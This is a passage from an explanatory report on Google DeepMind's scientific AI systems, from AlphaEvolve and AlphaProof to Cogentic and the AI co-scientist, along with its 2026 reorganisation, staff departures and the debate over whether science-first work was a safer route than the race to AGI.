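a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

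This needs fewer multiplications than it seems to, because a₁a₂ depends only on the first matrix and b₁b₂ only on the second, so a program can compute each once and use it for a whole row or column.

The trick assumes that b₂a₂ equals a₂b₂, which is true of numbers but generally false of matrices. Winograd's method therefore cannot be nested to multiply larger matrices, as Strassen's can. AlphaEvolve's method was the first that can be nested and uses only 48 multiplications. A footnote in the white paper mentions methods that cannot be nested. The claim was correct in its technical sense, but 48 was not a new record for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices of numbers, because Winograd's method had reached that count more than half a century earlier.

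The practical value is doubtful. The forum post counted 1,264 additions in AlphaEvolve's method, compared with 318 in a plain version of Strassen's. The method also used complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. Davis noted that multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so the count for ordinary matrices could be anywhere from 50 to 144. In June 2025 Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic answered Davis's objection in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, which matched AlphaEvolve's count of 48 without complex numbers.

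Applied recursively, the method with 48 multiplications has an exponent of about 2.79, well above the 2.37 that theorists had reached by other means. In August 2026 *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) lowered the theorists' figure by using AlphaEvolve to refine their approach. In October OpenAI published a method with a much lower exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, which Shpilka (2026) explained in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4*. On 24 November it released a 111-page proof, partly checked by computer, that 9/4 is the exact value, as Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The exponent concerns very large matrices and does not determine the minimum number of multiplications for small ones. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*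 lists finding a method with 47 multiplications for complex numbers as an unsolved problem, and its compilers doubt that 48 is the limit.

### What AlphaEvolve saved Google

AlphaEvolve's results inside Google were less famous but probably worth more. Google's scheduling software assigns computing jobs to machines, and a machine that has run out of memory may have idle processors that no job can use. AlphaEvolve found a formula a few lines long for ranking the machines. The team tested it in a simulator on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, then introduced it across Google's machines. Later measurements showed that it recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources, or $70 million for every $10 billion worth of machines.

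AlphaEvolve also sped up one of the basic operations in training Gemini by 23 per cent, cutting total training time by 1 per cent. In a third, more modest success, it removed unnecessary parts from a circuit in a Google chip, but Novikov and colleagues say that other design software independently found the same improvement.

All these figures are Google's own. They are more convincing than the earlier 40 per cent figure for data-centre cooling, because two of them describe effects on Google's total computing or on a whole training run. For the scheduling problem, Google chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning, the technique that had made DeepMind famous. AlphaEvolve's formula worked better, and engineers could read it, predict its behaviour and fix it. Google now offers AlphaEvolve to Google Cloud customers.

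### Two Mathematical Olympiads

A score works well for finding a better construction, but most mathematics consists of proofs, which are either right or wrong. AlphaProof used the proof checker Lean to check its proofs. DeepMind first had a language model translate about a million problems into Lean's formal language, with many versions of each, producing around 80 million statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them and learned from the attempts that Lean accepted. For very hard problems, it generated variations and trained on those before trying again.

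In July 2024 DeepMind tested AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. People translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the six, including the hardest, which only five contestants had solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours each, but AlphaProof took up to three days on a single problem.

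A year later, Google DeepMind entered a version of Gemini called Deep Think. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in English, within the contestants' time limit. It solved five of the six problems, and the contest's own graders gave it 35 points, enough for gold. OpenAI reported the same score for one of its models. A general language model had overtaken a specialised prover, but it lacked the prover's automatic check, so human experts had to read Gemini's proofs to find out whether they were right.

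### One case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture

By late 2026 Google had combined the two approaches. Its Cogentic system coordinates many Gemini 4 agents, which work out a proof in ordinary mathematical language and can then rewrite it for Lean to check. On 25 November Google posted six papers by Cogentic, totalling 274 pages. *Google Research Publishes Six Mathematics Papers Completed by AI* (Yang, 2026) reports that no human mathematician took part. One paper gives the first method for factoring whole numbers that uses no random choices and provably takes less than exponential time. The method is of theoretical interest only and does not threaten encryption.

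The best-known result followed on 2 December. Every whole number breaks down into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. If the system includes the square root of −5, for instance, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down further. Each such system has a class group, a finite collection of elements that measures how badly unique factorisation fails. If the group has only one element, factorisation is unique.

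In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how class groups behave on average. One prediction concerns the 5-torsion, the elements that return to the starting point when combined with themselves five times. The number of these elements is always a power of 5 (1, 5, 25 and so on). Cohen and Lenstra predicted that this number averages exactly 2 over all systems made by adding the square root of a negative number. The average would be 2 if, for example, three quarters of the systems had one such element and a quarter had five.

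Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn proved the corresponding statement for 3 in 1971. For 5, mathematicians could not even show that the average was finite, according to Xinzhiyuan's *Google's Hidden Gemini 4 Cracks a Number Theory Problem* (2026). If the prediction is right, the total number of these elements in all systems up to size X grows in proportion to X. The best limit anyone had proved, dating from 2000, allowed it to grow slightly faster than X^1.25.

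Cogentic proved that the average is 2 in a 191-page paper. A second, 70-page paper shows, among other things, that a definite share of these systems have a class group whose size is divisible by three. Google DeepMind says that the main theorems of both papers passed Lean's check, but on 3 December it had not yet published the code needed to repeat the check, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). By the lab's account, the system made the initial discovery and the later advances under the guidance of Carlo Pagano, a mathematician at Concordia University and DeepMind, who also used a second agent called Aletheia 2. The prediction remains open for every prime above 5. How much Pagano's guidance mattered is also unknown and cannot be determined from the Lean check.

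### The AI co-scientist

Biology has no equivalent of Lean. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, was meant to help there by proposing hypotheses for people to test. A scientist describes a research question in plain words, and several agents, all running on Gemini 2.0, divide up the work. One reads the literature and suggests hypotheses. Another criticises them as a reviewer would, and a third runs a tournament that compares pairs of hypotheses through simulated debate. The winners gain rating points, as in chess. Other agents improve and combine the highest-rated ideas, and the tournament continues.

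The AI co-scientist's loop resembles AlphaEvolve's, but a language model scores the ideas, so a false biological hypothesis can win every debate. AlphaEvolve largely avoids the errors language models make because it runs every candidate as a program, according to Novikov and colleagues.

The most widely reported test concerned how genes move between bacteria. José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London study pieces of DNA that travel from one bacterium to another in a protein shell. The shell needs a tail to get into a new cell, but the DNA has no instructions for making one. The researchers wanted to know how the same pieces reach very different species. After years of work, their laboratory had found, but not yet published, that the shells pick up tails from different viruses that infect bacteria, and that each kind of tail fits different species. The researchers put the question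 to the co-scientist, and two days later its top-ranked hypothesis was essentially their answer. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, which it did not.

*New Scientist* soon reported that the system had received a good deal of help. Its input included a 2023 paper from the same laboratory, whose title says that these pieces of DNA steal tails from viruses in order to spread. The researchers then thought the shells could take tails only from viruses in the same cell. The remaining step was to see that they could also use tails from elsewhere, and the magazine suggested that the program may have got there by overlooking the limitation that had held the humans back. Penadés replied that everything had been published, but in separate pieces, which the system had put together.

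The last step was much shorter than "a decade of work in two days" suggests, and most of the laboratory's years went into experiments that the co-scientist did not do. But Penadés and his colleagues knew the 2023 paper better than anyone, and reading it had not led them to take that step. Penadés said that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved them years. It might have, but the laboratory would have had to choose it over the four others the system offered.

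Tests of ideas that nobody had yet confirmed are better evidence. Google's own paper reported that several existing drugs the AI co-scientist proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia slowed the growth of cancer cells in the laboratory. In September 2025 Gary Peltz's group at Stanford published a test on liver fibrosis, or scarring. The co-scientist had proposed three kinds of drug target, and drugs for two of them reduced scarring in liver tissue grown from human cells. One of those drugs was vorinostat, an approved cancer drug. Drugs for two other targets, which Peltz had picked himself, did not help.

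Five targets are too few to compare Peltz's choices with the program's. If two of the five were going to work, both would be among the program's three by chance 30 per cent of the time. Steven O'Reilly, of the biotechnology company Alcyomics, also told *New Scientist* that the drugs in the liver work were already known to act against fibrosis. If he is right, the co-scientist again found something useful in the published literature, and patients with liver disease still need clinical trials to show whether it helps them.

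## From grand challenges to Gemini, 2023 to 2026

AlphaEvolve, the AI co-scientist and Cogentic all run on Gemini, the family of general models that Google made its first priority after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The release took Google by surprise, although Google researchers had invented the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT. According to The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a review of Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Sundar Pichai declared a "code red" and demanded that DeepMind turn to building a large language model. In April 2023 Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put Hassabis in charge of both.

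The two laboratories had worked very differently. Brain's researchers mostly chose their own projects and used credits to buy computing time, whose price varied with demand. Anna Goldie, who worked on the chip-layout program AlphaChip, recalls in The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026) that colleagues pooled their credits and used the credits of teammates who were asleep or on holiday.

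DeepMind's managers made more of the decisions from the top. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026) summarises Mallaby's account of their method, which Hassabis brought from video games. Researchers explored freely until the managers ended this phase, and then everyone worked on one shared codebase towards one defined result. DeepMind had built AlphaGo and AlphaFold this way. Mallaby credits this method with getting Gemini ahead of OpenAI's models on benchmarks within two and a half years of the merger. Hassabis has told him several times that building Gemini is no longer a distraction from AGI research.

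On this account, the merger changed DeepMind's goal more than its method, but the new goal had no end point. The AlphaGo team could stop after Seoul, and AlphaFold 2 had passed its test once CASP announced the scores. Language models are compared on dozens of tests at once, and rival companies release better ones every few months. Gemini 3 led the rankings in late 2025, but by August 2026 several companies' models had overtaken Google's best. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, quotes an engineer who had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time because there was always catching up to do.

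### Chips and people

Google publishes no figures for how it divides computing power or staff between science and Gemini. The best descriptions come from former researchers, several of whom now run start-ups and have an interest in explaining why they left. Andrew Dai told The Star that in 2024 a large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and that this led some people to abandon their work. Researchers who wanted more chips learned to pick short-term questions whose answers might go into the next Gemini. Ioannis Antonoglou, by contrast, remembers having plenty of computing power for AlphaGo.

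Pichai describes the priorities similarly, saying that Google's leaders make sure the laboratory has what it needs to build the best models, "because it's a foundation for everything we do". Google says it also weighs long-term research against the needs of customers. Some of those customers are competitors. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* summarises a CNBC report that researchers were frustrated at being short of chips while Google Cloud sold them to Anthropic.

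DeepMind continued to release scientific work after the merger, including GraphCast, AlphaFold 3 and AlphaEvolve. AlphaFold 2's final training run had been small by Google's standards, so a shortage of chips would not by itself have ruled out another project of that size. However, the experiments leading up to such a run use many more chips. The people who suffered most were probably those whose ideas needed more than spare chips and were too speculative to help Gemini.

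The only staffing figures come from outside Google DeepMind, from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that over the past year the company gained ground in machine learning for science and in robotics, but had a "net loss" in language models and related systems. Specialists in these systems made up 19.2 per cent of the people who left and 15.6 per cent of those who joined.

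The share of language-model specialists fell, but their number almost certainly rose. Zeki's latest figures show two people joining for every one who leaves. At that rate, 100 departures would remove 19 language-model specialists and 200 arrivals would add 31. The figures still count against the idea that Google was shrinking its science staff to support Gemini. But they describe people's expertise rather than their current work, and someone trained as a biologist may work on Gemini.

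Google DeepMind also became more secretive. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had toughened its internal review of research papers and imposed a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive ones about generative AI. The company said it remained committed to publishing. One former engineer told Nolan that everyone who had joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

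### The end of the AlphaFold team

On 29 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had broken up its AlphaFold team. The report drew on the newspaper's own analysis of job moves and on people familiar with the matter, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. The Decoder's summary, *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, says that the company had reassigned most of the original authors over the previous year, some to Gemini projects and others to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Isomorphic Labs. Nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left the company. Google DeepMind confirmed the moves.

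Zeki puts the losses much higher, at 13 of the AlphaFold 2 paper's 29 authors, or 45 per cent. The two counts use different lists, since the Financial Times combined the AlphaFold papers. Zeki may also have counted people who moved to Isomorphic as departures, while the Financial Times seems to have counted them separately.

Pushmeet Kohli, who leads the laboratory's AI for Science team, told the Financial Times that for nine years each project had focused on a concrete goal, but that "the strategy has evolved." His team now also builds systems on Gemini, known in the field as AI scientists, that help researchers and may eventually automate parts of their work. The laboratory still has people assigned to specific scientific problems, including fusion and enzyme design. The Decoder goes further than Kohli did when it concludes that the laboratory is abandoning the old approach.

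Kohli is also chief scientist of Google Cloud, according to Google's *Pushmeet Kohli*. Google Cloud already sells access to AlphaEvolve, and it could sell a general research assistant to any company with a laboratory. The new strategy therefore has a source of income that the old one lacked, since Google gave away AlphaFold 2's predictions.

A spokesperson told Scientific American that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. This makes the break-up look less like a sudden reaction to the troubles of 2026, but it also means the team was already dispersing within about ten months of the Nobel announcement in October 2024. The prize came 21 months before the Financial Times report, though The Next Web's *DeepMind won a Nobel for AlphaFold. Then it broke up the team* put the gap at less than a year.

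Two specialists outside Google were not alarmed by the decision. Debora Marks of Harvard asked, "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" John Moult, who co-founded CASP and has spent three decades critiquing structure predictions, called the decision "not surprising", because DeepMind had set itself a task with a clear test and had passed it.

Both were talking about the problem as CASP had posed it. Moult told Scientific American that a "whole string" of related problems remains, such as predicting the different shapes a protein takes as it works and how other molecules bind to it. DeepMind could have kept the team together to work on these. Alphabet is funding work on binding at Isomorphic, which keeps its best models secret, so biologists outside the company will get less from it than they got from AlphaFold 2. Moult doubts the break-up will do serious harm, because others are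 now doing the work. The rapid appearance of free rivals to AlphaFold 3 supports his view.

### What the departures say about prestige

In early 2026, John Jumper and his AlphaFold colleague Jonas Adler moved to Code Strike, an internal team trying to bring Google's coding models up to the level of Anthropic's and OpenAI's. In June, Jumper announced he was leaving for Anthropic after nearly nine years. Adler and Alexander Pritzel, another core member of the AlphaFold team, followed him. An employee told the Financial Times that the three departures had surprised people inside the company.

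David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, had left earlier in the year after nearly 13 years. His London start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, at a valuation of $5.1 billion. Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the chip-layout work, had founded Ricursive Intelligence in late 2025. Google had offered Goldie more computing power if she stayed, but she says she has since obtained about as much elsewhere and no longer needs to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission".

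Each flagship success made its leading scientists more valuable to Google but also made it easier for them to leave, because they could take most of their fame with them. Jumper joined Anthropic as a Nobel laureate, and investors would hardly have given Silver's new company $1.1 billion without AlphaGo and AlphaZero.

Money did not keep Noam Shazeer at Google either. The day before Jumper's announcement, Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, said he was joining OpenAI, less than two years after Google had reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring him back from his own start-up. The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* suggests that if neither prestige nor money could keep such people, the problem may be something else.

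The work itself may be one reason Silver and Jumper left. Both stayed through most of the years in which DeepMind gave them large teams and famous problems, and Jumper left for Anthropic within months of moving to coding. He has not publicly given that move as his reason, and neither he nor Anthropic has said what he will do there. He thanked Hassabis for letting him lead the AlphaFold team six months after his doctorate.

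Staff who spoke to Fortune gave other reasons for the year's departures, including large offers from competitors, frustration at being behind, and the hope of getting rich on shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before they went public. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned in June over Google's agreement to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks.

The famous names were part of a wider change, according to Zeki's data. In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for every one who left. In the third quarter of 2026, it hired two for every one who left. Some of that fall was inevitable, because a larger laboratory has more people who can leave. If hiring had stayed level and the same share of staff had left each year, the laboratory's growth of 27 per cent a year, according to Zeki, would have lowered the ratio to between 5 and 6. The rest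 of the fall reflects slower hiring, a higher departure rate or both. A quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic.

### The reshuffle of 5 August 2026

A week after the report on AlphaFold, Google announced that Hassabis would step down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and kept his job at Isomorphic. Nobody succeeded him as chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a co-author of the Atari papers and until then chief technology officer, took over the daily running of the laboratory as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai.

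In their public memos to staff, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis describe the change as something Hassabis wanted. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he needed time "to focus on the big picture". He would also do more at Isomorphic, because he had always thought improving human health should be AI's most important use. Pichai wrote that the two had long discussed a role in which Hassabis could put his full attention on "actively shaping the future of AGI". He put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini, its app and frontier AI research, and did not list the science teams among Kavukcuoglu's responsibilities.

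Kavukcuoglu told staff that his main concern was "the clearest possible path to delivering on our ambitious Gemini roadmap", Axios reported.

Many people saw the change as a demotion. Google had presented Gemini 3.5 Pro, its next flagship model, in May and promised it for June, but still had not released it in August. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, described the reshuffle in the context of that delay and the loss of Shazeer and Jumper. An Alphabet spokesperson told Reuters that Hassabis would have few direct reports. According to Cai, in *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*, senior people at Google Cloud were pleased because they expected Kavukcuoglu to make Gemini more of a product. Some former colleagues had long complained that Hassabis put science ahead of Google's income. Three people told Reuters that he had made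 winning a Nobel Prize one of DeepMind's business objectives.

Other reporting supports the memos. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking, who said that nobody had pushed him out. They said he had been passing his work on Gemini to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year and got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. Such sources are likely to be sympathetic to him, but The Information also wrote that Kavukcuoglu had in practice been running the laboratory from day to day, and it played down the announcement. An engineer on Gemini complained to Fortune of never having seen Hassabis walk around that part of the office, which is consistent with this account, though Google said he was often in the office.

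The change in leadership is unlikely to have begun as punishment for the delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro, though the delays may have determined when it came. If Hassabis began handing over responsibility in the summer of 2025, he did so before Gemini 3 succeeded and long before the delays. An engineer traces the delays to that same summer, when Google failed to give coding enough priority. Kavukcuoglu was by then taking on more of the responsibility, yet Google promoted him.

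Hassabis therefore seems to have left the post willingly. The laboratory still lost standing, because its head is now one of Pichai's senior vice-presidents. Hassabis had spent about six years trying to get DeepMind out of Google's control, and his departure removed one of the last formal signs that it was separate.

Jeff Dean, the laboratory's chief scientist, left on the same day with three colleagues to start Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. The company is a public benefit corporation, a form that lets directors weigh a social purpose against profit, and Google is an investor and its cloud provider. DeepMind's founders had asked for a similar arrangement in the years after 2015, with Google's money but without its control. Dean got this by starting a new company, which meant leaving behind the code, the Gemini models and nearly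 all the staff.

SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* gave the harshest verdict on the reshuffle, arguing that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory and that its chances of leading again had "dropped to zero". That forecast already looks rash, since Gemini 4 was among the strongest public models by December. SemiAnalysis also thought Google Cloud had won the internal contest for chips, but Google has published nothing to confirm or refute this.

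### Rivals take up the showcase

Google DeepMind's competitors were expanding into science while it was moving its scientists towards Gemini. In April 2026 Anthropic paid $400 million in shares for Coefficient Bio, a biotechnology start-up with fewer than ten employees. It also launched Claude Science, a set of tools for biology and drug discovery. The head of Anthropic's life sciences division has said he wants a substantial share of the world's life science research to use its Claude models. The Next Web pointed out that Jumper's arrival gave Anthropic a famous scientist to represent that ambition.

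Claude Science is a product for sale, and no outside test comparable to CASP shows how much it helps. OpenAI came closer to DeepMind's old approach by choosing problems that mathematicians already cared about. On 6 October 2026 it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026).

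DeepMind had put one team on one problem for four years to build AlphaFold, while OpenAI gave a single general model about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. The model made progress on about 9 per cent of them. This approach is also much safer for a company that wants attention, because few people will remember the 3,600 or so problems on which the model made no reported progress. DeepMind named its opponent in Seoul beforehand and could have lost in public.

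About 45 per cent of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) by the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. Mathematicians have to check the rest themselves.

### The Fields medallists' objection

Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had objected to this kind of campaign before OpenAI's release, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published on 11 September 2026. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems. But they argued that companies were harming mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real aim of understanding.

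The objection applies to any grand challenge whose test measures something other than what the field wants. It is a weak objection to AlphaFold 2, because biologists wanted the structures themselves and could use them straight away, even though the program did not explain how proteins fold. Mathematicians, however, seldom need to know only that a famous conjecture is true. Work on such problems has often been valuable for the ideas people developed along the way, and a correct proof that nobody has understood adds few of those.

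AI companies can fairly reply that people can study a proof, whoever found it. The two mathematicians in Linz improved on one of AlphaTensor's methods within days, though they had only one short algorithm to examine and already knew the subject well. Studying a release of 722 manuscripts would take far more work, and a computer check shows whether a proof is right but doesn't explain it.

The declaration changed neither OpenAI's plans nor Google's. OpenAI published its manuscripts 25 days later. Google followed with Cogentic's papers in November and December.

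## Whether science-first work was a safer path or a cover for the AGI race

The Fields medallists objected to how AI companies use famous problems. People also disagree about why DeepMind worked on such problems. Campaigners against AGI think companies should build narrow scientific systems instead. Hassabis describes these systems as a careful stage on the way to AGI. Other critics say they improve the moral reputation of a race to AGI that has little to do with curing diseases.

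### Tool AI as an alternative to AGI

Max Tegmark is an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. At a conference in Lisbon in November 2024, he asked the audience who wanted AI to help cure diseases, and many people raised their hands. When he asked who wanted AI that would make humanity economically obsolete, he saw no hands. Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI* (2024) reports that he was optimistic about tool AI (systems for specific problems) but called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable".

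Anthony Aguirre, another physicist at the institute, defines tool AI more precisely in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the danger comes from combining high capability, generality and autonomy in one system. Tool AI lacks at least one of these. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he gives AlphaGo as an example of a system that is "capable but narrow and very controllable", and he puts programs for scientific prediction in the same group.

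Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has proposed a more ambitious system called "Scientist AI". He and his colleagues describe it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would form theories to explain data and answer questions with probabilities, but it would have no goals of its own and would take no actions.

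| System | Highly capable | General | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that bids in auctions | No | No | Yes |
| Small language model | No | Yes | No |
| AlphaGo, AlphaFold | Yes | No | No |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| AGI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Bengio's Scientist AI is supposed to answer any kind of question, while AlphaFold answers only one. Aguirre warns that systems with two of the three properties carry more risk and need "major efforts to manage". Someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out each answer.

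Tegmark's plan for building safe tools has a similar difficulty. People would write an exact specification, and a powerful but untrusted AI would write a program and a proof that the program meets it. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, as Google DeepMind's work with Lean shows. But nobody can yet write a formal specification of a safe drug. The untrusted AI would also have to be very capable and fairly general, so the plan relies on systems close to the ones Tegmark wants to stop.

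Aguirre admits that doing without AGI would delay cures for diseases, and calls this "a real cost". He thinks the delay is worth accepting because people could still build AGI later, once they knew how to do so safely, but might not be able to undo a disaster.

### Science as a stage on the way to AGI

Hassabis has never proposed building AI tools and stopping short of AGI. He recalled that investors in 2010 were "quite confused" by the plan to solve intelligence first and everything else afterwards, "but we really meant it" (McDowell, 2026).

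He has described the place of science in that plan in different ways. In Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*, he recalled discussing with David Silver what to do after AlphaGo. He said games had been an efficient way to develop general algorithms, but "the end goal was to develop things like AlphaFold". In this account, DeepMind could begin the science as soon as its algorithms were good enough, whereas the 2010 plan put AGI first.

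Hassabis's best-known statement on the subject comes from an August 2025 interview with The Guardian, which Fanatical Futurist reprinted as *Hassabis thinks the AI revolution will be 10x bigger and faster* (2025). He said that if he had had his way, "we would have left [AI] in the lab for longer" and done more projects like AlphaFold, perhaps curing cancer.

Hassabis had urged caution before the chatbot race began, so his later remarks may not be just hindsight from a man whose company was behind in chatbots. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) recalls interviewing him a few weeks before ChatGPT's release. Hassabis said then that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", and compared some people in his field to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material. DeepMind also had its own chatbot, Sparrow, which it described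 in September 2022 but did not release to the public.

Sparrow supports the remark about the laboratory, but it also shows that DeepMind was working on more than science. The company had been training large language models since at least 2021. Hassabis wanted to release general AI later than OpenAI did, but he was still developing it.

According to Xinzhiyuan's *Nobel Laureate Hassabis Is Leaving Too* (2026), Hassabis thought the last stage of AGI research should resemble CERN, the European physics laboratory, with the best scientists working together.

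### Science as moral credit

The most direct statement of the critics' case is *What Was AlphaFold?*, a polemical essay by the Genuine Intelligence Project of the American Association of University Professors' North Carolina branch. It calls AlphaFold an interesting project with a real effect on a small part of medical research, but objects that AlphaFold "was taken as proof" of what "essentially-unrelated" AI products could do.

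The essay's best argument, made in a footnote, is that people who point to AlphaFold to defend the resources chatbots use are crediting chatbots with the benefits of a different system. Most biologists use AlphaFold by looking up a stored prediction, which takes hardly any computing, while a chatbot needs a data centre to answer each question.

The essay is less fair to AlphaFold as science. It says that such models "can only ever be right by accident", but AlphaFold's confidence scores predict fairly well which parts of a structure are accurate, and they couldn't if its successes were accidents. The essay also cites a survey by Hill and Stein in which only 6 per cent of structural biologists said they would always or usually trust predictions enough to skip experiments, but that is a much stricter standard than finding the predictions useful.

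Tegmark makes a related complaint without attacking the science. He told his audience in Lisbon to reject the argument that they could have useful tools only if they also accepted unregulated AGI. He compared that argument to claiming that society would lose vaccines unless it allowed human cloning.

Hassabis has given these critics some support. In Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, he suggests that scientific breakthroughs could help counter growing public opposition to AI. In his August 2026 memo, quoted in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role*, he wrote that it was time for AI "to prove its unequivocal value to the world", and gave curing cancer as the example.

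DeepMind has said since 2010 that it wanted to build AGI, so its science work was not a cover in the sense of hiding that goal. A more plausible criticism is that the public, and perhaps governments, gave the whole AI industry credit for DeepMind's science program, which had little in common with most of the industry's products. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

### What each view predicts

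Tegmark and Aguirre recommend a policy, and neither claims that DeepMind followed it. Their view yields predictions only about a laboratory that had adopted tool AI as an alternative to AGI. The other two views are partly about DeepMind's actual behaviour.

| | Alternative to AGI | Careful stage | Moral credit for a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Mostly on narrow tools | Moves to general models as they mature | Mostly on general models, while publicity features science |
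| Staffing | Scientists go on to the next scientific problem | Scientists move when a project has done its job | Scientists move when products need them |
| Publication | Open unless a tool is dangerous | Less open as the danger grows | Open when it brings prestige, closed when it costs money |
| Methods | Need not lead to AGI | Carry over to general systems | Carry over less than the publicity suggests |
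| Competition | The laboratory stays out of the race | It slows down or cooperates as AGI gets closer | It speeds up and keeps citing the science |

The spending figures rule out the idea that Google treated science as an alternative to building general models. Huxiu's *Hassabis Exits* (2026) puts Alphabet's capital spending at nearly $200 billion a year, most of it for AI. At that rate, Alphabet spends $2.7 billion, the amount investors had put into Isomorphic Labs by October 2026, in about five days. The comparison shows only the difference in scale, because some of the $200 billion pays for computers that cloud customers and scientific teams use. It doesn't show whether the science was a careful stage on the way to AGI or a publicity exercise, since general models would be expected to take most of the money in either case.

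The staffing evidence is mixed. Google DeepMind dispersed the AlphaFold team and moved some members to Gemini, but outside data show that it also gained specialists in machine learning for science. A company that wanted science only for publicity would have had little reason to hire more of them.

The critics have the stronger case on publication. DeepMind's clearest restrictions protected Isomorphic's business and Gemini's lead, whereas a laboratory worried about dangerous knowledge would restrict what could do harm. Hassabis told Semafor that "there's so much commercial pressure" that his company can no longer share some things as openly, which he called a shame but understandable. The free AlphaFold database is harder for the critics to explain. It brought Google prestige, as they would expect, but it also gave competitors something valuable.

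DeepMind's projects differed in how much their methods carried over to general AI. Learning from results that a computer can check carried over from games to reasoning models. AlphaFold 2 contributed much less, as far as the public record shows, and the main influence was from general AI to science. Its network relies heavily on attention, a technique that was already central to language models, and by 2026 Google's newest scientific systems ran on Gemini. This fits the 2010 plan to build general intelligence first and then use it to solve scientific problems, but it does not support describing AlphaFold as a technical step towards AGI.

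Competition had the clearest effect on the laboratory's behaviour. Two months after Hassabis advised against moving fast, Google was hurrying to answer ChatGPT. According to Xinzhiyuan, DeepMind's founders made Google promise in 2014 never to use their technology for military purposes or surveillance. In February 2025, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote, Google dropped its wider pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. In 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. There is no international AGI laboratory modelled on CERN.

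Evidence from before ChatGPT suggests that Hassabis saw science as a careful stage in the development of AGI, and he may have believed this throughout. But his beliefs did not determine how Google behaved once it had a serious competitor.

### Whether DeepMind started the race

AlphaGo could not have started the race to AGI, though people sometimes say it did. OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015, before DeepMind revealed AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui on 27 January 2016. The match in Seoul followed in March.

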